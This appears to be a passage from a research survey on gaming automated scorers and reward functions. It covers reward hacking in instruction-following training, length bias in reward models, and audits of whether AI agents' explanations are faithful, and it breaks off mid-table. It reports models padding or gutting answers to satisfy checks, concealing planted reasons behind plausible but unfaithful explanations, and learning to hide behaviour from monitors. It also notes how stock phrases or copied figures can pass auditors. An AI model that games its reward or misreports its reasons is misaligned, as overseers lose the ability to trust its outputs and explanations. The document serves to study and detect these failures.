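The second detector uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to measure how predictable an essay's wording is. Shuffled sentences and BABEL's odd word combinations are hard to predict, so they stand out. Like the outlier method of Das and colleagues, the detector needs only normal essays for training. Singla's team reports nearly perfect accuracy. A memorised template would probably pass, because fluent stock phrases are among the easiest text for a language model to predict.

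### A scorer that looks for specified behaviours

Walsh and Ivan tested a different design in 2026. Their scorer grades a situational judgement test, which describes a difficult situation and asks what the student would do. In one scenario, two friends, Kendra and Alex, lead a group project. Kendra wants a strict schedule, while Alex wants the group to have more say. The question asks how the two friends could have worked with the group to make a realistic plan, and a good answer suggests ways to handle the disagreement.

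The scorer first uses a language model from the GPT-5 family to look for specified behaviours that belong to the skill being tested, such as proposing a way to resolve the conflict. A regression with weights that people can inspect then combines these findings into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan built the system from 26,571 human-graded answers by 910 students and report that it performs about as well as trained human raters.

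For the robustness tests, they chose 545 answers from 318 students. For each of the 30 questions, they took up to two answers from each of ten score bands, so that weak and strong answers were both fairly represented. They then altered every answer and scored it again, following the basic method Higgins and Heilman had proposed.

The table shows what happened when they added text. The last column gives the change in standard deviations.

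| Version of the answer | Average words | Average score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| Answer pasted in twice | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase | 66.0 | 3.28 | +0.16 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but did not raise their scores. This is a good result because the added words were relevant and grammatical, and earlier scorers tended to reward that kind of padding. Duplicating the answer lowered students' scores by 0.29 points on average, whereas some writers who had repeated paragraphs in essays scored by e-rater got top marks.

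The stock phrase was a promise to approach the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner". Adding it raised scores by only 0.17 points, but it was only about a dozen words long and would fit almost any question on the test. The spread of scores also narrowed from 1.17 to 1.02, much more than when the added sentences had no effect, so weak answers probably gained more than strong ones. The phrase adds little to an answer that already shows respect, but it may earn a weak answer credit for behaviour that the writer only claims.

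### Spelling, reading level and off-topic answers

The test is meant to measure judgement, not writing ability, so Walsh and Ivan also checked whether poor writing lowered the score. They replaced, deleted or inserted random characters. Scores hardly changed until the error rate passed 30%, at which point "scoring system" had become "ecsrind sytv". The effect was −0.70 at 40% and −1.28 at 50%.

In an essay exam, this would look like overstability, since a scorer that ignores damage to the text isn't grading the writing. Here the developers wanted this behavior. Whether a scorer should respond to a change depends on the construct it is meant to measure, so nobody can call it robust without first specifying that construct.

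A second language model then rewrote the answers at different reading levels, based on a standard index of word and sentence length. The originals averaged grade 10.5. Walsh and Ivan emphasise that sets of answers up to about six reading grades apart got nearly equal scores. One answer kept its score of 4.6 when its reading level dropped from grade 11.7 to grade 2.5.

The full results are a little less reassuring, because average scores rose almost steadily with reading level, from 2.89 at grade 3.2 to 3.22 at grade 13.2. This difference of a third of a point is larger than the effect of duplicating the answer. The scorer may give slightly higher scores to sophisticated prose, but the simplest versions were also the shortest, at 42 words compared with about 49 for the most complex, so the rewriting may have removed some of the content. Human graders could have settled this by scoring the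 rewritten answers, but the study used only the machine.

The last experiment paired students' answers with the wrong questions. When the new question tested a different skill from the original, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69, and 35% of the answers got the minimum score of 1. When it tested the same skill, the average fell only to 2.38, and 13% got the minimum.

Measured from the scale's minimum of 1, an answer to the wrong question kept about two-thirds of its marks if both questions tested the same skill. Walsh and Ivan reasonably see the difference between the two results as evidence that the scorer responds to different behaviours in different places. But the results also suggest that a student could memorise one good answer about collaboration and use it for every question on collaboration, changing a few names to fit. The answers tested here were honest ones matched to the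 wrong question by chance, so a passage written for reuse would probably do better. Walsh and Ivan recommend adding flags for unusual answers, since many off-topic ones still scored above the minimum.

### Why this design may have held up

In e-rater's weighted sum, another paragraph can add to the count of discourse elements even if it says nothing new. When a language model lists an answer's behaviours instead, repeating the same proposal for resolving the conflict, word for word, doesn't add another behaviour to the list. The regression uses only that list, so it can't learn to reward length directly unless length is on it, however closely length tracks the human grades.

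The developers also chose the behaviours because they define the skill, whereas Page's proxes only stood in for quality. With a language model, developers can score something much closer to the construct, and a student who tries to display those behaviours has to write at least some of what a human rater would want to see.

The form of the text can still affect the score under this design. Pasting in a second copy lowered the average by 0.29 points, even though it didn't change which behaviours were present. Walsh and Ivan think the repetition made the answers less clear. If so, clarity affects how the language model judges the behaviours, and other qualities of the writing might too. Padding lowered scores in this test, but the design doesn't guarantee that it always will.

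The results may also come more from the model than from the design. Walsh and Ivan used a capable language model and warn that weaker ones may not do as well. They didn't ask the same model to grade the answers directly, without the list of behaviours and the regression. That comparison would show which part of the system was responsible for the results.

### A conflicting result and the limits of the test

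Ravindran and Choi found the opposite effect in a 2025 conference paper. According to Walsh and Ivan, duplicating a response in that study raised its average score by 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. The gain was 19% of the available range, while the loss in Walsh and Ivan's own test was 7% of the range in that test. Walsh and Ivan describe the earlier scorer as "transformer-based", meaning that it used the type of neural network behind both BERT and today's language models. Ravindran and Choi's title calls it "LLM-based".

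The two studies used different tests as well as different scorers, so comparing them can't show that a list of behaviours removes length bias. However, the results show that a modern network can still give a student a higher score for pasting in the same text twice. Hearing that a grader "uses a language model" therefore gives a developer very little information about whether padding will raise its scores.

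Walsh and Ivan's result is the more encouraging of the two, but they tested the scorer under easy conditions. Both researchers disclose that they work for Acuity Insights, which runs the assessment. They studied one scorer on one test, which students take mainly for feedback and have little reason to game. The answers averaged 54 words, so even a duplicated answer was shorter than many paragraphs in an exam essay. The study is therefore less informative about long essays, but its answers were close in length to the explanations that developers might demand from an agent.

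More importantly, Walsh and Ivan did not adapt their alterations to the scorer. They chose them in advance and applied each one once, whereas Pearson's candidates changed their templates after the detector arrived, and Singla's three-word strings came from a search guided by the scorer. A similar search here might start with the stock phrase, since it was the only addition that worked. If the effect accumulated, six such phrases would add about a point. The gains would probably shrink as the phrases began to repeat the same behaviours, but someone who knew the list of behaviours could write a different phrase for each one. Walsh and Ivan call for more work on such phrases, alone and in combination, and the ETS patent describes software that could run the combinations automatically.

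## Language models trained on word counts, keyword rules and length-biased scores

In most of the essay cases, a person chose to use padding, rare words or a template. When the check is part of a language model's training, the training can produce padding and keyword lists without anyone choosing them, even if the developer wanted good answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, though the process doesn't require the intent that "hacking" implies.

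### How training strengthens whatever scores well

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. For the kind of training in this section, the steps are roughly these:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
2. A program or a second model gives each answer a number, called the reward.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.
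4. The software repeats this with new prompts, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

Suppose a prompt asks for at least 300 words about a battle. One answer gets there by giving facts, and another by repeating a paragraph. If the reward depends only on word count, both answers get the same reward, and training makes both kinds of answer more likely. If repetition is easier for the model to produce, the model will repeat itself more. This doesn't require the model to plan any deception. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which slows this change.

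### Instructions that a program can verify

The length and wording rules in this kind of training mostly come from IFEval, a test introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Human grading was slow and expensive, and a language model's grades might be wrong, so they chose instructions that a short program can verify. They listed 25 kinds of instruction and wrote 541 prompts, most of which attach one to three of these instructions to an ordinary request. Three of the 25 are almost exactly the rules in the specimen validator: write at least a given number of words, include certain keywords and leave out others.

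Even these simple checks produced errors. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent a match. Zhou and colleagues added a looser score, which repeats the check after removing the formatting, the first line or the last line. But this score may wrongly pass an answer that exceeds a word limit, because removing the first line can bring it under the limit. GPT-4 obeyed every instruction in 77% of the prompts on the strict score and 79% on the loose one.

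IFEval measures whether a model obeys instructions, and a useless answer can get full marks. That did little harm while developers only used it as a test, but they then began to use its checking programs as rewards.

### Better compliance, worse answers

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained several models this way, including Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. They also built IFBench, a test with 58 kinds of rule that were not used in training. The table shows three versions of Tülu 3. AlpacaEval is a test of general answer quality in which a language model compares each answer with another model's.

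| Test | Before | Trained on rules only | Trained on rules and a preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training the model on rules improved its compliance even with unfamiliar rules, so it hadn't just memorised the ones used in training. But its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, which suggests that it had kept most of its abilities but was using them less.

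Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example. The prompt asks what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and requires at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, five uses of "interview" and four other keywords, including "shoulder". The part of the answer they print only repeats the keywords in bold, without addressing the price.

Later studies found the same pattern. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained small models in five setups. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27% to 45%, while answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality fell by about two points on average where training turned a failure into a pass, and by 1.3 points where the model passed both before and after training.

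A language-model judge may favour long answers, and this training made answers much shorter, from 485 to 152 tokens on average for one model. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from a bias against short answers. That bias can't explain all of the loss, because another reward that Yoon and colleagues tried produced answers averaging 1,677 tokens, and the judge rated those even lower.

Large commercial-scale models show signs of the problem too. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checking program gave this answer full marks, but the judges rated its quality 2. Yoon's team also compared three released pairs of OLMo 3 models, before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In every pair, the later model followed the rules better but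 gave worse answers. The training also covered other tasks, so the wording rules may not be the only cause.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the rule set from Pyatkin's team, with a reward of 1 for meeting every rule and almost nothing otherwise. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word used more than four times. The model answered with the single word "China" and received the full reward.

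The flower-shop answer was padded and this one was nearly empty, but both were easy ways to meet the rules. A 972-word minimum encourages repetition, and a limit on repeated words encourages stopping early. A minimum length would have rejected "China" and accepted the keyword list.

### Rewarding the answer as well as the rule

The obvious remedy is to also reward something closer to what the score is meant to measure. For the last column of the table above, Pyatkin's team added a preference score from a model trained to predict which answers people like. An answer that met at least some of the rules gained a point if its preference score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the lost quality, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to less than 5.

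In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) rewarded an answer only if it passed scripted rule checks and a language model judged that it did what the user wanted. To measure gaming, they wrote trap instructions and counted how often the model fell for them. One trap asked for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and the model fell for it if it just copied the word "title" from the example. A model trained with the scripted checks alone fell for up to 66% of the traps. In the comparison that Guo's team highlights, adding the language model's judgment cut the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A small judge worked nearly as well as a larger one. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did not solve the problem.

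*VerIF* (2025) suggests that code and a language model are useful for different things. It reports that a reward combining the two reached 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the code and 74.7% without the language model. On CFBench, a broader test, the combination scored 72%, the language model alone 73%, and code alone 59%.

Goldstein's team wrote content requirements into the task prompts, which ask for a document in sections and say what each section has to discuss. Meeting these requirements earns most of the reward. By the end of training on the older rule set, 38% of the model's answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1, compared with none under the content requirements. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the two training sets covered different topics, but a version with prompts in the older style also avoided this problem.

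The judge that checked the content accepted 45 of the 78 test answers that human labelers had rejected, but it was still enough to prevent the collapse, at least over a few hundred steps. Goldstein and colleagues found gains of only 0.9 and 0.3 points on two outside tests, so the content requirements mainly prevented harm.

Yoon's team looked for a remedy that needs no judge. They started from Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of an answer, given a request and a rule, into two parts that depend on the answer:

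log p(answer | request, rule) = log p(rule met | answer, request) + log p(answer | request) + constant

A reward for compliance covers only the first part. The second part is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without the rule. "China" is a very unlikely reply to a request for a chapter of history, so it would score very low on this part. The original model can calculate this likelihood because it works by predicting text.

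Adding the likelihood directly to the reward created a new way to game it. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the model produced the long, repetitive answers mentioned above, and quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9. Yoon and colleagues therefore give a fixed bonus only when the likelihood is within a range. The bottom of the range is based on text the original model writes when given the rule, and the top on text it writes without the rule. Above the top, the reward drops to zero. Outlier detection for essays likewise treats values as suspect when they are too high as well as too low.

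With this method, compliance rose only from 27% to 35%, less than half the gain from rules alone, but quality stayed at about 4.6 and the models kept answering the question.

### Length bias that nobody wrote into a rule

Many qualities, such as helpfulness, can't be checked by a short program. Developers instead collect pairs of answers with a record of which one people preferred, and train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score r. The usual formula is:

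chance of preferring answer 1 = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores without being programmed to. If people choose the longer answer slightly more often, length helps predict their choices, just as it helped Page's regression predict teachers' grades. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking.

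Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from this training came from longer answers. They grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the reward before and after training within each range. Any gain within a range couldn't be due to the model writing longer answers.

| Source of the preferences | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
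|---|---|---|
| People judging answers to general questions | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Votes on a technical question site | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Synthetic conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The 2% figure is unreliable because the trained model's answers to general questions were so much longer that few fell into the same length groups as the old ones. When the researchers held the model closer to its starting point, the figure was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

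They then threw away the reward model and rewarded only length, with the highest reward at a target L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

A panel of language-model judges preferred the answers from length training to the original model's about as often as it preferred answers from normal training: 56% against 58% on the general questions, 59% against 58% on the technical ones and 64% against 63% on the conversations. The judges may well have favored length, but training for length also changed something else they favored. When Singhal's team picked the longest of eight answers from the original model to each general question, these won only 48% of the time, although they were longer than the answers from length training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting kept the model from adding nonsense and led it to add description instead.

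The reward model had learned little about general questions beyond the length bias. The normal version picked the answer people had preferred 61.5% of the time. After training on pairs balanced for length, it picked that answer 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. These were small models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a score can appear to measure helpfulness while relying mostly on length.

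### Correcting a score for length

If a score's length bias is known, statistics can remove some of it afterwards. The best-known example is the correction that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced for AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions. For each instruction, a version of GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the final score is the tested model's win rate.

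The original score was easy to change with a prompt. The baseline model wins 50% of the time against itself, by definition. It won 22.9% of the time when the researchers told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

To correct for this, Dubois's team fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

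The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term stands for how good the model is, and the third for how hard the instruction is. The length term is φ × tanh(d / s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's length bias when judging that model. Because tanh flattens out, an extra hundred words count for less when the gap is already large. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the probability. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

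After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the model ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, also rose from .94 to .98. Because the comparison covered only 38 models, that improvement could be partly luck.

Dubois and colleagues noticed that the correction could be gamed. A developer could shorten a model's answers wherever it was doing badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and restore the lost points. They limited this by keeping φ small. Some manipulation was still possible, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports moving a model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths.

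The length correction is useful for comparing models over hundreds of answers, but it doesn't show whether a particular long answer is padded, which a validator has to decide. It also has to be fitted to each judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of language-model judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them 2 points less. Applying a correction fitted to GPT-4o-mini would move Phi-4-mini further from people's preferences.

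### Taking length out of the reward

Researchers have also tried to remove length bias during training. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the relation between length and reward isn't linear, so they train a small model to learn its shape and use that to correct the reward model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales the rewards. In its experiments, standard training doubled the average length of an eight-billion-parameter model's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaled rewards, the average stayed almost the same, at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a test of chat quality still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

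Training a model to write shorter answers may introduce a different fault, however. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. As the penalty rose, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy.

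Their explanation is that doubts and qualifications add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, with four runs at each penalty, so the size of the effect may differ with other models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who measured only that and length would have thought the penalty had worked.

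Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported the evidence needed to show that a method had removed a bias and not just moved it to another feature. They also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can show which happened, because the trained model will write different answers from those in the set. They advised training against the corrected reward, looking at what the model then writes, and measuring features the correction didn't target. The 2001 challenge to e-rater followed similar logic.

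### The same rule as a reward and as a filter

A developer can use the specimen validator to supply a reward during training or to filter explanations from a finished agent. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of an agent's 100 explanations are sound and 10 are filler, and that the validator accepts 45 of the sound ones and 9 of the filler. It rejects the other sound explanations because they are short or lack the required phrase.

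Used only as a filter, the check passes 45 sound explanations and 9 pieces of filler. This raises filler from 10% of the total to 17%, and the share stays there because the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the developer instead trains the agent to write like the accepted explanations and repeats the process. If the acceptance rates stay the same, the ratio of filler to sound explanations grows by a factor of 1.8 each round, and after five rounds 68% of explanations are filler. In real training, the rates may not stay the same. The agent might learn to put its sound reasons into the required form, which would even out the rates.

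Bayes' rule helps explain the difference between filtering a model's outputs and training the model. A filter only selects from what the unchanged model would have written anyway, so the second part of the formula, how natural the text is as a reply, still affects the output. Training on compliance alone can gradually weaken that effect.

This protection is weaker if the agent's instructions include the rule. Without any further training, the frontier models that Yoon's team tested gave worse answers when the request included a rule. The small models also had the rules from the start, and training on those rules still lowered their average quality from 4.5 to 3.0. These results are the closest available comparison between stating a rule and training on it, but they concern general requests, not explanations of actions.

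Many IFBench rules are also harder to meet than a 40-word minimum. Yoon's team found the greatest loss of quality with the hardest rules, which restrict individual words. A capable agent can probably meet the specimen validator's rules without leaving anything out, and if all its answers to a prompt pass, the rule does not lead training to favor one over another. An easy rule should therefore do less damage, though it may still do some, since the answers in Goldstein's experiment kept shrinking after the reward had reached its maximum.

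Guo's team kept their trap instructions out of training for a related reason. If a measure contributes to the reward, the model can learn to satisfy it, and the measure is then a less reliable sign of what the model is doing. Checks on behaviour have the same problem. There is evidence that a model trained under a monitor can learn to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

Leaving a validator out of the reward is not enough to keep it out of training. Developers often improve an agent by training it on records of its successful work. If those records include only actions whose explanations passed the validator, the next version will learn from the validator's choices.

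## Checking explanations against evidence and behaviour

Most exam essays argue for an opinion, which a grader can't check against a record. An agent's explanation is usually easier to check. If an agent says it deleted a folder because nobody had opened the files in a year, a program can look up when somebody last opened them. A developer can also test whether the agent would have deleted the folder if people were still using it. Several studies from 2026 check explanations in similar ways.

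### Plausible explanations that leave out the cause

A plausible explanation only has to convince someone who sees it and the action, while a faithful one reports what actually led to the action. Suppose a model decides in its private reasoning to leave Albert Einstein off a list of the century's greatest scientists because it hates humans. When a user asks why he is missing, the model gives the plausible but unfaithful reply that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention.

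Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, produced this example on purpose. They asked three open models that write out their reasoning before answering for 50 lists of this kind. Each list had one item, such as Einstein, that the models almost always included. The researchers then planted a sentence in the model's reasoning that told it to leave the item out and gave a reason. Some reasons were hateful, while others were respectable, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

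| Model | Item still listed (hateful / respectable reason) | Planted reason admitted (hateful / respectable) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

Without a planted reason, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the planted text changed their answers. They seldom disclosed this, and did so least often when the planted reason was hateful, which is when an overseer would most want to know. One disclosure described an "emotionally charged instruction" in the model's private reasoning, so that model could evidently still read the planted text when it replied.

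The exact rates are less certain. Hao and colleagues counted a reply as an admission only if the model repeated the planted reason and accepted it as its own, so vaguer admissions didn't count. It is also unclear from the paper whether they asked the question only when the item was missing or after all 30,000 lists. If they asked every time, many of DeepSeek-R1's replies concerned an omission that never happened, which would lower its rate. And because the researchers wrote the hateful sentences, a model may have disowned them partly because its training discourages such language.

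### Comparing a poker player's reasons with the odds

Poker is a convenient place to compare explanations with facts because a program can compute most of the facts. It can estimate a player's equity, meaning the chance of winning the hand, by dealing the unseen cards at random many times. It can then compare the equity with the pot odds:

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

If the pot holds 15 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.40. Calling then gains chips on average only if the player wins more than 40% of the time. So if a player claims to have called because the odds were good, a program can check that claim.

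In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play against each other and five rule-based programs. Before each move, the model wrote a short reason and filled in a form with its intended move and the claims behind it. Two kinds of auditor, a program with fixed rules and a language model, then compared the reason with the odds and the move. The program penalised contradictions and missing claims. The language model read the whole decision and flagged explanations as "rationalised" if they contradicted the facts, gave an implausible justification or left out something relevant.

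| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Flagged by fixed rules | Flagged by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
| Flop (three shared cards) | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| Turn (a fourth card) | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| River (a fifth card) | 192 | 39% | 65% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as the game gets more complicated. But the auditors also seem to become less reliable. The correlation between the two kinds of audit fell from .78 before the shared cards were dealt to .67 on the flop, so some of the extra flags may be the language models' mistakes. The fixed rules flagged all 278 moves that the study classes as high-risk, and those moves account for more than half of the rules' flags. Since the rules flag these moves however well the player explains them, their flags probably depend more on the move than on the explanation.

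It is also fairly easy to pass this check with a false explanation. The study gave each player its computed equity in the prompt, so a player could choose a move for any reason, copy the correct number and claim that it chose based on the odds. If the facts are right and fit the move, neither auditor has grounds to object. The main experiments didn't include a player trained or prompted to do this.

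Another of the team's experiments comes closer to testing what caused a move. Each player kept a numerical profile of its opponents, including how aggressive they seemed, and could see it when deciding. The researchers changed one number in a profile and replayed the same decision. Changing an opponent's aggressiveness altered the move 26% of the time, and the shifts were in the expected direction in 89% of cases. The profiles evidently influenced the players at least some of the time, which an auditor could not have established by reading the players' reasons.

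### Whether the decision follows from the reasoning

Yufeng Wang, who was not on the TriEx team, also used poker in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) to find where a player's actions stop matching its reasoning. The mismatch could be between the reasoning and the decision the player announces, or between that decision and the move it makes.

When players had to state their decision on a labelled line, it almost always matched their move. The two differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

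A cruder measurement, in which a program searched the players' ordinary prose for phrases such as "should raise", exaggerated the mismatch at least twelvefold. It gave mismatches of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Players often mention a move they are about to reject, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the program frequently mistook the rejected move for the chosen one. It made these errors even though nobody had written the text to deceive it.

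To examine the reasoning itself, Wang had players write four labelled lines: their estimated equity, the pot odds, a rule and their decision. The prompt supplied the rule:

- fold if equity is below the pot odds;
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds;
- otherwise call.

These players did not receive the computed equity, so they had to estimate it and could be wrong. Haiku made the decision the rule required for the true equity 62% of the time. Wang could trace the cause of 653 of its errors. In 38% of them the estimate was badly off, and 29% were borderline cases. In the other 33%, or 218 cases, Haiku contradicted the rule it had just written down. In one, it estimated its equity at 0.42 against pot odds of 0.167, which required a raise, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". In all but one of the 218 cases, Haiku played more cautiously than the rule required.

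Wang treats these contradictions as failures of reasoning, and in a sense they are. But the rule came from the prompt, and "marginal strength" may well have been the real reason Haiku called. If so, its explanation was accurate and contradicted only a rule that hadn't really guided its decision. A consistency check flags that explanation, although it may be more faithful than one that follows the rule.

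DeepSeek-Reasoner shows the opposite risk. Only 8% of its traceable errors contradicted the rule, but more than half involved a bad estimate, and about four-fifths of its larger misjudgements put the equity too low. A low estimate makes a cautious move look consistent with the rule. Wang interprets this pattern as poor estimation, but it would also appear if the model chose its move first and then wrote down a number to fit. Comparing the estimate with the computed equity exposes the error in both cases, but it can't show whether the move or the estimate came first.

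Wang also told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without second thoughts about the quality of the hand. Contradictions fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. This prompt helps a player pass the check by following the rule, not by disguising departures from it.

### Judging each reason by what it cites

An agent's reasons usually rest on documents, messages or logs, and few concern odds that a program can compute. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the agent to cite a source for every reason.

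In the test, the agent chooses one of three options for a user, such as whether to buy an insurance policy. It receives a shuffled list of information that includes two to five genuine items and two to five manipulative ones, such as fake reviews or claims that an offer is about to expire. The list doesn't identify which items are manipulative. The agent states its choice and gives one to four reasons, each with the number of the item it relies on.

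A language-model judge, which is told which items are genuine, then scores each reason from 0 to 100. It considers only how well the cited genuine items support the reason, and it is instructed to ignore whether the choice was right. A reason that rests on a manipulative item scores 0. As in Walsh and Ivan's scorer, the language model answers narrow questions and a formula calculates the result from its answers.

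The judge appears to do this narrow task well. On 60 cases, its scores correlated at .93 with those of human annotators, and using a judge from another company changed the average scores by about one point at most. Judges with broader tasks may be easier to sway, since other research has found that confident wording raises the success rates they give to agents.

Huang and colleagues also used the support score to train three small models, which makes this the only check in this section that anyone has tested under that kind of pressure. The reward for each answer was:

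reward = −1 + 1.5 × D + 0.5 × F

D is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and F is the average support score on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct choice with fully supported reasons scores 1, a correct choice with no support scores 0.5, and a wrong choice scores at most −0.5.

| Model | Average support score before → after | Correct choices before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62% → 91% | 54% → 66% |
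| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% → 99% | 59% → 71% |
| Marin-8B | 46% → 95% | 52% → 80% |

The models chose better after training, so the reward affected their choices as well as their explanations. But support scores rose much more than accuracy for all three models, partly because the models gave fewer reasons. They averaged between 3.4 and 3.7 reasons per answer before training and between 2.3 and 2.9 afterwards. Because F is an average, leaving out a weak reason raises it. For example, four reasons that score 100, 100, 60 and 20 average 70, and dropping the last two raises the average to 100.

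Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the models also learned to use evidence better, because support rose from 76–81% to 94–99% when they counted only correct choices. That comparison doesn't prove that they did, since the models may also have dropped weak reasons from their correct answers. Dropping an unsupported claim usually helps the reader, but it makes the explanation less faithful if the model's choice actually depended on that claim.

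A sample of 100 answers from the trained Marin model shows a more obvious gap. The reasons had good support in 89 answers, but the choice was wrong in 19 of those. One user asked whether the evidence supported a claim that outsiders had influenced a policy decision. The genuine items refuted the claim. The model cited one of them for the fact that the decision had relied only on authorised evidence, but then answered that the claim was supported. The judge found no fault because the cited item did contain that fact.

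A false explanation can therefore pass by stating something true and citing a genuine item for it, even if the statement isn't the agent's real reason or a good reason for the choice. Huang and colleagues address this by scoring the choice separately, but that requires knowing in advance the right answer and which items are genuine. A developer can have this information on a benchmark, but will seldom have it for an agent doing real work. The main training results also don't show what would happen if a developer rewarded the support score alone, because the reward gave the correct choice three times as much weight as the support score.

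### Predicting what the model will do in a similar case

Some unfaithful explanations fit both the facts and the action. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again sparing the women. The first decision alone would not have shown that the explanation was unfaithful.

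Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, which covered subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For each pair, the procedure is as follows:

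1. The model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar case from the same dataset. In most of the datasets, it differs from the first in no more than two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the model will answer the similar case. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
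4. The model answers the similar case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The researchers average the accuracy of five predictors and calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, a gain of 35%. A gain of 0 would mean the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions worse. In the study, an explanation counts as "highly misleading" when all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The table gives both measures for some of the models.

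| Model | Gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|
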